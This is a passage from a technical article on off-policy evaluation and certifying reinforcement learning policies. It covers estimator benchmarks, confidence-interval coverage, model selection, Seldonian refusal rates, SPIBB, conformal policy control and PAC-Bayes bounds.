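Newer estimators have lower errors, mostly because of better generative models. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) describes energy-based transition models, published in 2024, as the state of the art on DOPE. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on the log to generate short pieces of trajectory. Pieces of eight steps worked best. During evaluation, the method steers each piece towards actions the target policy would take and away from those the behaviour policy tends to take,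 then joins the pieces into whole episodes. Its baselines do not include energy-based models.

Goli and colleagues used three D4RL robots, each with ten target policies and episodes of 768 steps. The table gives the root-mean-square error as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, with the rank correlation in brackets.

| Estimator | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
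| FQE | 0.66 (0.17) | 0.62 (0.41) | 0.95 (−0.03) |
| Importance sampling | 0.62 (−0.06) | 0.49 (0.51) | 0.43 (0.57) |
| Doubly robust | 0.57 (0.69) | 0.29 (0.50) | 1.01 (−0.48) |
| Density ratios | 0.66 (−0.09) | 0.64 (0.42) | 0.30 (0.80) |
| Step-by-step model | 0.18 (0.52) | 0.41 (0.65) | 0.69 (0.32) |
| Whole-episode diffusion | 0.30 (0.36) | 0.73 (−0.07) | 0.23 (0.50) |
| STITCH-OPE | 0.10 (0.76) | 0.26 (0.63) | 0.43 (0.87) |

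(The published errors are logarithms, converted here as natural ones. In base 10, STITCH-OPE's error on Hopper would be 0.005, which is hard to reconcile with a rank correlation of only 0.76.)

Goli and colleagues count STITCH-OPE as best in 11 of 15 comparisons, which also include two simpler control tasks and regret. Always guessing the midpoint between the best and worst policies would give an error of at most 0.5, and FQE's error was higher than that on all three robots. On the half-cheetah, STITCH-OPE had the best ranking in the table and an error of 0.43, while whole-episode diffusion had about half that error but a much poorer ranking.

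Episode length still matters. In a separate test on Hopper, importance sampling's error was 0.02 with 128-step episodes (the second lowest, after STITCH-OPE's) and 0.44 with 1,000-step episodes. STITCH-OPE's error rose from 0.01 to 0.20. Some of this growth occurs because longer episodes have larger returns, while all the errors are expressed as fractions of the same range.

Deng and Hanna (2026), in *Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation*, evaluate policies with two levels. The upper level picks a skill, such as walking towards the next waypoint, and the robot keeps using that skill until it ends. Ordinary FQE requires a policy that depends only on the current situation, so it has to treat the robot as if it picked a new skill at every step. As a result, it accurately evaluates a policy that keeps switching skills instead of the one users want to evaluate. In the largest AntMaze, its mean squared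 error was 1.96 for the switching policy and 14.85 for the intended one. More data cannot close that gap, and in one test FQE's error stayed level while the log grew twentyfold.

They address this by including the active skill in the situation, which reduced the error in that maze to 0.84. Importance sampling had an error of 79.2, even though it alone received labels showing which skill was active in the log. On a button puzzle with a 4 × 6 grid, its weights diverged numerically and gave no usable estimate. Importance sampling was more competitive in a small gridworld with short episodes.

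Two more benchmarks date from November 2026. *DECODE* (2026) presents decomposable environments for controlled evaluation of sequential decisions. It cites the other benchmark, JUBILEE, an environment for off-policy evaluation in debt collection.

### Few studies measure intervals

The studies by Voloshin, Fu, Fujimoto, Goli, Deng and their colleagues all measure the accuracy of point estimates. The ± that often follows a number in these studies describes how much the measured accuracy varies between runs with different random seeds. Deng and Hanna's 95 per cent intervals, for example, are for the mean squared error, not the policy's return.

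An estimate's error can be much larger than its spread across seeds. In Goli and colleagues' half-cheetah test, FQE's logarithmic error was −0.05, with a standard error of 0.00 over five seeds. FQE's estimates were therefore off by about 95 per cent of the gap between the best and worst policies, and the error was almost identical for every seed. A developer who took the spread between seeds as a confidence interval would have had a very narrow interval far from the true value.

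Three studies do look at confidence:

- Mandyam and colleagues propose two ways to estimate confidence intervals for off-policy evaluation from real and synthetic data together. The previous section gives the widths and measured coverage.
- *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) measures the coverage and length of 90 per cent prediction intervals over 50 or 100 simulated repetitions and reports better results than a competing method on both. Its networks are small (the one that estimates the behaviour policy has two hidden layers of 32 neurons), and the intervals, like other conformal ones, are for a single return.
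- Koul (2022), in *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence*, noted that little work had directly tested the confidence values of offline comparisons. Koul's benchmark adds questions about which of two policies is better to existing logs. It measures how the risk of error changes with the share of questions a method answers, so it does not measure the coverage of an interval.

Measuring coverage also takes more repetitions than deep benchmarks usually include. If all the intervals in 10 repetitions contain the true return, the exact binomial bound shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the real coverage is at least 74 per cent. The bound falls to 55 per cent with 5 repetitions and to 37 per cent with the 3 that Fujimoto and colleagues used on Atari. Establishing 95 per cent coverage takes 59 repetitions without a miss. Each repetition needs a new log from the same behaviour policy,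 but DOPE supplies one fixed log per dataset. Testing many policies on that log does not replace repetitions, because an unrepresentative log can skew the estimates for all of them.

Steier suggests that a narrow interval centred above the behaviour policy's value is a sign that deployment is safe. A certificate requires the lower end of the interval to be above that value, and the interval must contain the evaluated policy's true value as often as claimed.

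### What a published error would certify

In RL Unplugged, the best model's average absolute error on the cheetah-running task was 4.64. Suppose a developer wants to turn this score into a certificate for a new policy, that the policy is drawn at random from the same pool as the benchmark's policies, and that 4.64 is the exact average for that pool.

Markov's inequality limits the chance that a non-negative quantity exceeds a multiple of its average. At δ = 0.05 the multiple is 20, so the estimate exceeds the true return by more than 20 × 4.64 = 93 with probability at most 5 per cent. If the model estimates a return of 150, the certified return is 57 on a scale from 0 to 199. By Hoeffding's inequality, seven direct runs of the policy would give the same margin.

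The cheetah was one of the model's best tasks. On the humanoid, the average error was 20.95, so the margin is 419, more than twice the scale. At the model's median error of 9.71, the margin is 194, which makes the certificate vacuous for nearly any estimate.

A root-mean-square error gives a smaller multiple, 1/√δ or about 4.5. STITCH-OPE's error on Hopper then gives a margin of 0.43 of the gap between the best and worst policies. The margin is 1.18 of the gap on the walker and 1.91 on the half-cheetah, so on those two tasks a policy could be certified as better than the worst one only if its estimated value exceeded the best policy's value.

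Each policy's error would be more useful than the average error. With 19 benchmark policies, the largest overestimate is a valid 95 per cent margin for a new policy, because the new policy has at most a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest overestimate of all 20. This requires running the 19 policies to measure their errors, and the new policy has to come from the same pool. Snapshots from a single training run are a poor match for a finished policy. The match is worse if the developer picked the new policy for its high estimate, since the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

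### Choosing an estimator without the true returns

Identifying the winners in the tables above requires the true returns, which a developer with only a log does not have. The developer must still choose a network size, a learning rate and a stopping point for FQE, and a learned model requires similar choices. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem because a developer who uses off-policy evaluation to tune the training algorithm needs some other way to tune off-policy evaluation.

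Deng and Hanna developed two versions of their method, one that estimates the behaviour policy and one that does not, and the choice between them can matter more than the amount of data. On the small button puzzle, with a log from a two-level policy, the mean squared error was 10,600 for the first version and 600 for the second. With a log from an ordinary policy, the first version had the lower error on four of five tasks. They recommend the second version when nobody knows how the log was generated.

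One partial solution is to fix the settings in advance. Voloshin and colleagues took theirs from publications, released code or the methods' inventors, and Deng and Hanna used standard defaults. This prevents anyone from picking settings that happen to look good, but the defaults may not suit the task.

Developers can also tune on a related task with known returns. Fu and colleagues tuned the variational power method this way, using the true returns on Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole. The method still had the highest median error across the nine tasks, and its rank correlation on Cartpole itself was 0.01.

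Machine learning practitioners usually compare candidates by their prediction error on held-out data, but for value functions this can favour the wrong candidate. Suppose a cart reaches a junction that leads with equal probability to a clear aisle, where it earns 1, or a blocked one, where it earns 0. The true values are 0.5 for the junction, 1 for the clear aisle and 0 for the blocked one. A wrong candidate assigns them 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3.

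The true function predicts 0.5 at the junction, where the outcome that follows is 1 or 0, so its squared error there is 0.25. It makes no error in the aisles. The wrong candidate has an average squared error of 0.065 at the junction and 0.065 in the aisles, or 0.13 in total. The wrong candidate therefore has the lower error on held-out data, even though it overestimates the return by 0.1. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) explains that chance variation in the outcomes adds a different amount to each candidate's squared error.

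Liu and colleagues' selector, LSTD-Tournament, avoids squaring. It scores a candidate Qᵢ by

largest over k of | average of Q_k(s, a) × [ Qᵢ(s, a) − r − γQᵢ(s′, π) ] |

where Q_k runs over all the candidates. The term in square brackets is minus the residual from the kernel method, so the true function's score approaches 0 as the log grows. In the junction example, with no discounting, the wrong candidate's score approaches 0.0375, and the selector picks the true function.

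Liu and colleagues needed candidate value functions of known quality to test selectors. Training these with FQE was unreliable because it often diverged, so they altered the Hopper simulator in various ways and computed each version's value function by running the policy in it. LSTD-Tournament did better than earlier selectors in these tests.

Its theorem also bounds the error of the selected estimate. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound is

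(24 / σ) × √( ln(8m/δ) / n )

where m is the number of candidates, n is the number of logged steps, and σ measures how easily the log can tell the true function from the others. With ten candidates, δ = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, an error of at most 0.1 requires about 42 million steps. The theorem assumes that one of the candidates is exactly right and that the steps are independent. σ depends on the true function, so a user cannot calculate it, and it approaches zero when two candidates are nearly the same, as often happens when they differ only in a learning rate.

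Van der Laan and colleagues instead multiply the prediction errors by differences between candidates and subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the difference. Their guarantee holds even when candidates are nearly identical and none is exactly right, though it needs other conditions on the environment or the weights. In their tests, the simplest version was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament on Hopper and about as accurate on DOPE. The guarantee only compares the selected candidate with the best one available, so if every candidate is far off, the selected one will be too.

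A few online runs can make up for much of this. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (2021) starts from the offline estimates, then chooses which policy to run next, using each result to update its predictions for policies that act similarly. A simpler version is to run only the policies with the highest offline estimates. Regret@5 measures how much return is lost by choosing only from the top five. By Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05, a margin of 0.1 for all five policies at once takes 231 episodes each, or 1,155 in total. Testing 50 policies this way would take 17,300 episodes. If the offline ranking is poor, the shortlist may leave out the best policy, but the certificates for the five remain valid because they depend only on the new runs.

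## Splitting the data and handling a refusal

In the last example, the shortlist came from a log and the certificates came from new runs, so no data was used both to choose a policy and to test it. A developer who cannot run new policies has to split the log, using one part to choose a policy and the other to test it.

### Why the data that chose a policy cannot also test it

An algorithm that tests two policies on the same log and returns one that passes can have an error rate of 2δ. For example, if δ = 0.05 and both policies are slightly below the threshold, each has about a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. The error rate stays near 5 per cent if both policies pass on the same logs, but rises to about 10 per cent if they pass on different ones.

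The developer can make one of two standard corrections: test all the candidates on all the data but allow each test only a share of δ, or use part of the data to search for a candidate and the rest to test that candidate once. With a t-test and a large sample, using a fifth of the data for the search widens the margin by 12 per cent. Testing two candidates on all the data at δ/2 each widens it by 19 per cent, and testing twenty at δ/20 each widens it by 71 per cent. Using half the data for the search widens it as much as testing five candidates.

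The split therefore gives the narrower margin even when there are only two candidates. However, it tests only one candidate, which the search has to find with a small part of the data. Thomas and colleagues avoided a split in their 2019 diabetes experiment because they had only 27 candidates, each a range of settings for the dose calculator. They computed 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the current treatment, and gave each an error probability of 0.05/28. Dividing δ among all the possible policies is unworkable for a network with millions of weights, so the remaining options are a split or the PAC-Bayes bounds of the next section.

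### High Confidence Policy Improvement

The 2015 algorithm by Thomas and colleagues searches for a policy that is likely to pass:

1. Put a fifth of the logged trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. For each policy in the search, use the training set to predict the lower bound that the test set will give. The prediction combines the mean and variance of the training data with the size of the test set.
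3. If the predicted bound is below the threshold, the policy's score is that bound. Otherwise, its score is its estimated return. The policy with the highest score becomes the candidate.
4. Compute the candidate's lower bound from the test set, once. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the threshold, and otherwise return No Solution Found.

The search uses the scoring rule to find first any policy that should pass, and then the best of those. If a policy differs greatly from the one that collected the log, its importance weights vary widely, so its predicted bound is low even if its estimated return is high. Mistakes in the search can lead to a refusal or a mediocre policy, but they do not weaken the guarantee.

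The predictions tend to be too optimistic, since the search favours policies that were lucky on the training set. With few trajectories, it often finds a candidate that looks excellent and then fails. In their 2019 regression algorithms, Thomas and colleagues doubled the predicted margin of the t-test to make such failures rarer. The 2015 algorithm has an optional remedy, which is to search only among mixtures of the old policy and a new one:

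mixed policy = α × new policy + (1 − α) × old policy

If the old policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixed policy's probability for that action lies between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation, repeatedly optimising a policy on most of the training set and scoring it on the rest.

### Exact, t-test and bootstrap bounds

The guarantee is only as good as the bound in step 4, and Thomas and colleagues compared three bounds. The first, the exact bound, cuts off large weighted returns. The second uses a t-test, which assumes that the average weighted return is normally distributed. The third uses BCa, a version of the bootstrap that corrects for skewed data.

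The exact bound never erred on the heavy-tailed simulated data. On the same data, the t-test's error rate was well below the allowed 5 per cent with 20 samples and approached 5 per cent as the sample size grew to 2,000, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5 per cent throughout. Neither the t-test nor the bootstrap can guarantee an error rate of at most 5 per cent for every distribution.

A heavy upper tail makes the t-test's lower bounds conservative, but its upper bounds on a rare harm can be far too low. If harm occurs in 1 per cent of episodes, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 test episodes contain no harm. In that case, both the t-test and the bootstrap give an upper bound of zero on the harm rate.

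On mountain car, Thomas and colleagues ran the algorithm 100 times at each of four log sizes. With the exact bound, the algorithm never changed the policy when it had 50 trajectories. It found improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when it used cross-validated mixtures. The t-test needed less data than the exact bound, and the bootstrap needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, the algorithm reached an optimal policy using any of the three. These policies were simple functions of the car's position and speed, so we can infer little from these results about how much data a deep network would need.

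An incremental version, Daedalus, collects a batch of trajectories with the best policy certified so far, tries to certify a better one, and repeats. With 200 trajectories and either approximate bound, it reached an average return of 0.70 to 0.86 on mountain car, compared with about 0.6 for a single pass over a log of the same size. Each improved policy generates data more relevant to the next one.

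In these incremental runs, the error rate was below 0.6 per cent on mountain car for every bound, against the 5 per cent allowed, and zero in a small gridworld and an advertising task. Thomas and colleagues ran a version called Daedalus2, which keeps its old test data after those data have influenced which policy runs next. Its exact guarantee therefore holds only until the policy first changes, and the low error rates after that are an empirical result.

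### The chance of refusing a good policy

δ limits how often a bad policy passes, but it does not limit how often a good one fails. Suppose a new cart policy has a true expected return 0.02 above the threshold, its returns have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the owner tests it on 400 fresh shifts.

The average of 400 returns has a standard error of 0.3/√400 = 0.015. At δ = 0.05, the t-test's margin is 1.65 standard errors, or 0.0247, so the policy passes only if its average is at least that far above the threshold. Its expected return is only 0.02 above the threshold, so its average must exceed its expected return by 0.0047, about a third of a standard error. This happens 38 per cent of the time, so this good policy is refused 62 per cent of the time. Hoeffding's margin is 0.061, so the average would have to exceed the expected return by 2.7 standard errors, and the refusal rate is 99.7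 per cent.

To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, the policy's true advantage must cover the margin plus another 1.28 standard errors. For the t-test, this gives

n = ( (1.645 + 1.282) × 0.3 / 0.02 )² ≈ 1,930 episodes

| True advantage over the threshold | Refused by t-test, 400 episodes | Refused by Hoeffding, 400 episodes | Episodes for a 90% chance, t-test | Episodes for a 90% chance, Hoeffding |
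|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 62% | 99.7% | 1,930 | 6,470 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 77% | 310 | 1,030 |
| 0.10 | Almost never | 0.5% | 80 | 260 |

Halving the advantage quadruples the number of episodes needed, so certifying a small improvement takes many episodes even with direct runs. If the 1,930 episodes are the four-fifths of a dataset left after a split, the whole dataset must contain about 2,410. With logged data, the test uses the standard deviation of the weighted returns. If the weights raise it from 0.3 to 1.5, the test needs about 25 times as many episodes.

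### Refusal rates in later studies

In the 2019 diabetes experiment, where one episode was one day of treatment, Thomas and colleagues' algorithm returned a policy in some trials after a month of simulated data and in every trial after about five months. It used a t-test and reduced the variance of its estimates with an imperfect model of the patient.

The Seldonian Toolkit, a software library for building such algorithms, includes a similar study, *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*. Over 100 trials, the first policies passed the safety test with about 15 days of data, but it took about 1,000 days of data for every trial to return one. No returned policy broke the safety constraint. The two studies used different simulators, patients and searches, so no single difference explains the gap between five months and nearly three years. The toolkit's algorithm searched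 a continuous range of dose settings and kept half the data for the safety test.

The search also overfitted. When the range could be any size, the search shrank it until it contained only a few logged days that happened to go well. A penalty on small ranges did not fully solve this, so the developers fixed the size in advance.

In *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues present a method for certifying a policy for an agent that has to work with unfamiliar teammates. For the largest task, a foraging game with 25-step episodes, they trained neural networks with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and made seven policies by adding random actions to three saved versions. Four of these policies were candidates, and the other three collected the logs. Each candidate's test used a quarter of δ.

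The method needed about 5,000 logged episodes before it returned policies consistently. With 10,000 episodes and the t-test, it returned one in about 75 per cent of runs and refused in the rest. An empirical Bernstein bound did slightly worse. In a two-player version of blackjack, also with trained networks, the method again needed about 5,000 episodes. Step-wise importance weighting without a learned value function certified none of the blackjack candidates, even with 10,000 episodes.

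Zorzi and colleagues were limited mainly by the value function they used to reduce the variance. They computed it from a table of about 31,000 situation-action pairs, and their attempts to replace the table with a neural network failed. The method returned no bad policy in the foraging game, but 30 runs at each log size are only enough to show that the error rate is below about 10 per cent.

### Responses to a refusal

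Collecting more data is the most direct response. The cart with an advantage of 0.02 would need about 1,930 shifts instead of 400. The owner cannot keep adding shifts and repeating the t-test until the policy passes, for the reasons given in the section on direct runs, but a betting test allows this. The owner can also start again with a new candidate and add the old test data to the training set, as long as the new candidate is tested on fresh data.

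Lowering the threshold does not make the bound less reliable if the candidate and δ stay the same. A lower bound of 0.68 is wrong with probability at most δ whether the owner was hoping for 0.70 or 0.60. But if the old policy earns 0.70, the certificate no longer rules out that the new one is worse.

A third response is to test a candidate closer to the old policy. In the earlier example, a cart passes 20 junctions. The old policy turns at random and earns 0.60 on average, while always turning left earns 0.80. The table shows what happens if the owner mixes the two policies and uses the old policy's log to certify a return above 0.60. The last column uses a normal approximation for the t-test.

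| α | Expected return | Mean squared weight | Logged shifts for a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 1.2 | 2,800 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 2.2 | 3,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 87 | 43,000 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1,050,000 | 145 million |

Getting a fifth of the improvement takes 3,300 shifts, while getting all of it takes 145 million. The owner can deploy the mixture with α = 0.2, collect a new log with it, and then take another step, which is how Daedalus works. Each step needs its own test and its own share of δ.

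If the old policy is acceptable, the owner who keeps it loses only the possible improvement. Thomas and colleagues argue that even when there is no old policy, a shortage of data does not justify ignoring the safety constraint. They suggest that a weaker standard might be possible, under which an algorithm may return any solution that a third party could not show to be harmful using the same data. An algorithm could then return a solution with any amount of data, but a lack of evidence of harm is a much weaker claim than a certificate.

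The last option is to try another candidate on the same test set. If the developer learns only that each candidate failed, the training data determine the whole sequence of candidates up to the first pass, so the total error probability is at most the sum of the δs. (For k attempts with Daedalus, Thomas and colleagues give a limit of 2δ, evidently a misprint for kδ.) Planning for five attempts, each at δ = 0.01, raises the number of episodes needed for a 90 per cent chance of passing from 1,930 to 2,930. If the developer uses the test scores to design the next candidate, this bound no longer holds, because the test set has become training data.

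### Changing the policy only where there are data

Baseline bootstrapping replaces the final yes-or-no decision on the whole new policy with a separate decision for each action in each situation. SPIBB, the method in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), counts how often each action appears in the log in each situation. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the best action whose count meets the threshold.

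Suppose the old cart policy turns left at a junction with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.3 and goes forward with probability 0.2. The log contains hundreds of left and right turns but only six cases of going forward. The estimated returns are 0.80 for left, 0.60 for right and 0.95 for forward. An ordinary algorithm would always go forward, based on six shifts that happened to go well. With a threshold of 50 cases, SPIBB keeps the probability of going forward at 0.2 and assigns the remaining 0.8 to turning left.

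The deep version, SPIBB-DQN, builds this rule into the training of a deep Q-network (DQN), which predicts the return of each action. The training target for a logged step is

r + γ × [ Σ over rare actions of π_b(a|s′) Q(s′, a) + (total π_b of the common actions) × (highest Q among them) ]

where π_b is the old policy and s′ is the next situation. At the junction, the term in square brackets is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.83, whereas an ordinary DQN would use 0.95. The lucky estimate still enters the target, but only with the weight that the old policy gave it.

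In an environment with finitely many situations, SPIBB provably produces a new policy that is, with high probability, at least about as good as the old one. A robot's camera almost never records the same image twice, so exact counts are useless there. SPIBB-DQN instead uses pseudo-counts, which estimate how familiar a situation is, but errors in these estimates can let the new policy change how often it takes an action that has little data behind it.

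The user also has to choose the count threshold. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which applies SPIBB-DQN to the angle of mobile network antennas, describes the two extremes. With a very high threshold the algorithm reproduces the old policy, and with a threshold of zero it becomes an ordinary DQN with no protection. The deep version has no formula for the threshold that corresponds to δ = 0.05.

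*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) avoids the sharp cutoff, under which an action seen 49 times cannot change at all and one seen 50 times can change completely, by allowing small changes to uncertain actions. The method also has a DQN version. Both methods always return a policy, which at worst is close to the old one. Developers who want a certificate for the result can use either method to propose a candidate and then test it on separate data.

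### Conformal Policy Control

*Conformal Policy Control* also interpolates between an old policy and a new one, but it uses data to decide how far to go. It starts with a safe policy whose average loss is known to be acceptable and an optimised policy that nobody has tested. The loss might be 1 if an action breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. The deployed policy's probability for each action is proportional to

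min( optimised probability, β × safe probability )

Suppose the safe policy gives left, right and forward probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the optimised policy gives them 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70. With β = 2, the cap reduces forward from 0.70 to 0.02. After rescaling, the three probabilities are about 0.63, 0.31 and 0.06. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimised policy.

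The algorithm raises β step by step from its lowest value. At each step, it reweights the losses recorded under the safe policy to estimate the loss of the capped policy, then adds one imaginary observation with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight. It stops just before the total exceeds the user's limit, which is also called α but is unrelated to the mixing proportion above. Because every smaller β must also pass, this search is less biased towards policies whose estimated loss is low by chance than simply picking the largest β that looks safe.

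A correction remains in the theorem:

average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures the relative change in β if one observation were replaced. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the guaranteed limit is 0.24. The theorem also requires exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated protein-design task. Without control, more than 80 per cent of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method kept the infeasible share near the chosen limit, and limits above 0.6 gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because fewer trials were wasted. In another experiment, on choosing training data for regression, the method kept violations at the target of 20 per cent.

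This guarantee is weaker than a certificate at level δ because it averages over the datasets that might have arisen. The average loss can be 0.2 even if one dataset in ten leads to a policy with a loss of 0.65, as long as the others average 0.15. A developer who deploys many policies may accept that, but someone who deploys a single policy in a hospital may not. The method also needs a safe policy to start from, so it doesn't help in applications that lack one, where a refusal is most awkward.

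### When a refusal is informative

The best evidence that refusal protects users comes from the diabetes experiments. In one, Thomas and colleagues changed the constraint to forbid any increase in the time spent with high blood sugar. They found that each of the 27 candidates would either break the constraint or lower the expected return, and the algorithm refused in every trial. In the original experiment, the algorithm began to return policies often at about 75 days of data. An algorithm without the safety test needed about the same amount of data before 95 per cent of its policies were safe. Most of the refusals therefore came when deploying a new policy would have been risky.

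The opposing view is that a method which mostly refuses is useless, however low its error rate. If a study reports only error rates, readers cannot tell a good method from one that always refuses. In the 2019 paper's regression example, which predicted the aptitude of simulated job applicants, the version with Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 applicants before it returned a solution more than half the time. The t-test version needed about 10,000, and its error rate also stayed below δ.

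A refusal is stronger evidence against a policy when a good policy would have been more likely to pass. Suppose the owner thinks a cart is equally likely to be 0.02 above the threshold or just below it. If the cart is refused after a t-test on 400 shifts, the probability that it is good falls from 50 to 40 per cent. If the test uses Hoeffding's inequality instead, a refusal leaves the probability at 50 per cent. With a t-test on 1,930 shifts, a refusal lowers it to about 10 per cent.

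Low pass rates can also make the certificates that are issued less reliable. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are good and the rest are just below the threshold, a t-test on 400 shifts per candidate passes 38 good ones and 45 bad ones. Increasing the test to 1,930 shifts per candidate raises the number of good ones that pass to 90, but 45 bad ones still pass.

A developer can do these calculations before collecting any data, using a guess at the standard deviation and the smallest improvement worth having. If the chance of passing is too low, the developer can collect more data, aim for a larger improvement or not run the test. The harm from waiting depends on the old policy. In the Seldonian Toolkit study, each episode is a day of one patient's life, and a patient whose current dose often causes low blood sugar keeps that dose until a new one passes.

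## Certifying with PAC-Bayes bounds

If a developer splits a log into training and test trajectories, no trajectory can be used both to improve the policy and to certify it. A PAC-Bayes bound lets the developer use the same trajectories for both (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). However, the bound applies to a random choice among many similar networks instead of a single network, and it includes a penalty that grows as training moves the distribution over networks further from a starting distribution fixed in advance.

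### From counting networks to measuring a distance

A common network for controlling the simulated half-cheetah has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 73,000 weights. With 32-bit weights, the counting bound's margin after 100 episodes is 90 times the range of the return, because the bound divides δ equally among all possible networks.

Equal shares are wasteful, because training will never produce most of these networks. A developer could instead give larger shares to the networks that training is more likely to produce, as long as the shares add up to at most 1 and do not depend on the data. A network with a share of 1/1,000 would have a margin of 0.22 after 100 episodes at δ = 0.05. But there are so many networks that nearly all the shares must be tiny, and nobody can predict exactly which network training will produce.

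PAC-Bayes theory gets around this by certifying a neighbourhood of networks. The bound has four parts:

- The reference distribution μ sets the shares. It is often a normal distribution around some starting weights, and the developer fixes it before seeing the data. The literature calls it the prior.
- The trained distribution ρ, or posterior, describes the networks that the developer will use after training. The policy draws one network from ρ at the start of each episode.
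- The distance KL(ρ‖μ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them: the average, over networks drawn from ρ, of ln(probability under ρ / probability under μ).
- The data term is the average return in the data, again over networks drawn from ρ.

Suppose the reference spreads its probability equally over 1,000 networks. If training selects one of them, the distance is ln 1,000 = 6.9, and the penalty is about the same as in the counting bound. If training selects an even mix of 100 networks that work about equally well, the distance is only ln 10 = 2.3.

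For n independent episodes with returns between 0 and 1, one version of the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true return under ρ ≥ data term − √( (KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(√2/δ)) / n )

The argument has four steps:

1. Take one fixed network and let Δ be the difference between its true expected return and its average return in the data. Large differences are so rare that e^(nΔ²), averaged over all possible datasets, is at most √2.
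2. Average over networks drawn from μ as well. Since μ does not depend on the data, the result is still at most √2.
3. By Markov's inequality, the average of e^(nΔ²) over μ exceeds √2/δ for the actual dataset with probability at most δ.
4. For every distribution ρ, the average of nΔ² is at most KL(ρ‖μ) plus the logarithm of the average of e^(nΔ²) over μ. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the margin.

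Only the fourth step involves ρ, and it holds for every ρ at once. The developer can therefore use the same data to search for the distribution ρ with the highest bound, without further correction.

If μ and ρ are normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the distance is half the number of weights times (shift/σ)², where the shift is how far training typically moves a weight. The table gives the result for the half-cheetah network at δ = 0.05.

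| Typical shift of a weight | Distance | Margin, 100 episodes | Margin, 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| 0.01σ | 3.7 | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| 0.1σ | 367 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| σ | 36,700 | 19 | 1.9 |

A margin above 1 is vacuous. Network size still matters, but a large network can get a useful certificate if training barely changes its weights. A larger σ also reduces the distance, but the policy must then work well with more noise in its weights. The certificate covers networks drawn from ρ, but not the single network at the centre of ρ, which developers would usually prefer to deploy.

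### Compared with a held-out half

Suppose the developer trains on half the episodes and tests one network on the other half. Hoeffding's margin is then √(ln(1/δ)/n), where n is still the size of the whole dataset. This is smaller than the PAC-Bayes margin above, even if the distance in the PAC-Bayes margin is zero.

PAC-Bayes therefore helps only if it produces a better policy. With 1,000 episodes and a distance of 10, the PAC-Bayes margin is 0.116, compared with 0.055 when half the episodes are held out for testing. Training on the 500 episodes that would otherwise be held out would have to raise the expected return by about 0.06 to break even. Some PAC-Bayes inequalities are tighter than this one when losses are close to zero, but the corresponding held-out tests are also tighter in that case.

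Developers can shorten the distance by training the reference on part of the data and computing the bound on the rest. The bound is still valid because the reference does not depend on the episodes used to compute the bound, but this method brings back the data split that PAC-Bayes was supposed to avoid.

### Example environments as data

Computing the data term requires knowing the return of every network in the distribution on the same data. This is easy in supervised learning, where any network can classify a stored image, but harder in reinforcement learning, because a different network would have taken different actions and produced different episodes.

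Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, solve this by treating whole environments as the data. A developer with a set of simulated rooms can run any network in each of them, so the data term needs no importance weights. The bound then limits the policy's expected cost in new rooms from the same distribution. They train policies by minimising this bound, using stochastic gradient descent for neural networks. They applied the method to simulated obstacle avoidance and to a network that grasps objects, and flew a small drone, the Parrot Swing, through different obstacle courses.

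Here n is the number of environments, so running the robot for longer in the same 100 rooms does not increase n. The method suits cases where environments are scarce. For example, if each room requires a survey and a 3D model, setting half of them aside may leave the robot with too few to learn from.

### Discounting and dependent steps

Logged trajectories are harder to use. The early bounds for reinforcement learning, by Fard and Pineau in 2010 and by both with Szepesvári in 2011, were impractical for long episodes. The 2011 bound limited the error of a value function through its Bellman error, the amount by which the function violates the Bellman equation at a single step. With a discount factor γ, one-step errors can add up over about 1/(1 − γ) steps, and values can be 1/(1 − γ) times as large as a reward. The data needed grow with the square of the product of these two factors, or (1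 − γ)^−4. This is a factor of 10,000 at γ = 0.9 and 100 million at γ = 0.99, a standard setting for robot control.

*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) bounds the discounted return directly, which reduces the scaling to (1 − γ)^−1. Steps within an episode depend on each other, so the theorem includes a mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the robot's state stops depending on where it started.

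They also show why it is risky to model the Bellman errors themselves as a Markov chain, as some other PAC-Bayes work has done. Suppose situations A and B both give no reward, but A leads to endless rewards of +1 and B to endless rewards of −1. If future rewards are fully discounted, a value function that is zero everywhere has an error of 0 in both A and B. The next error is +1 after A and −1 after B, so the current error is not enough to predict the next one.

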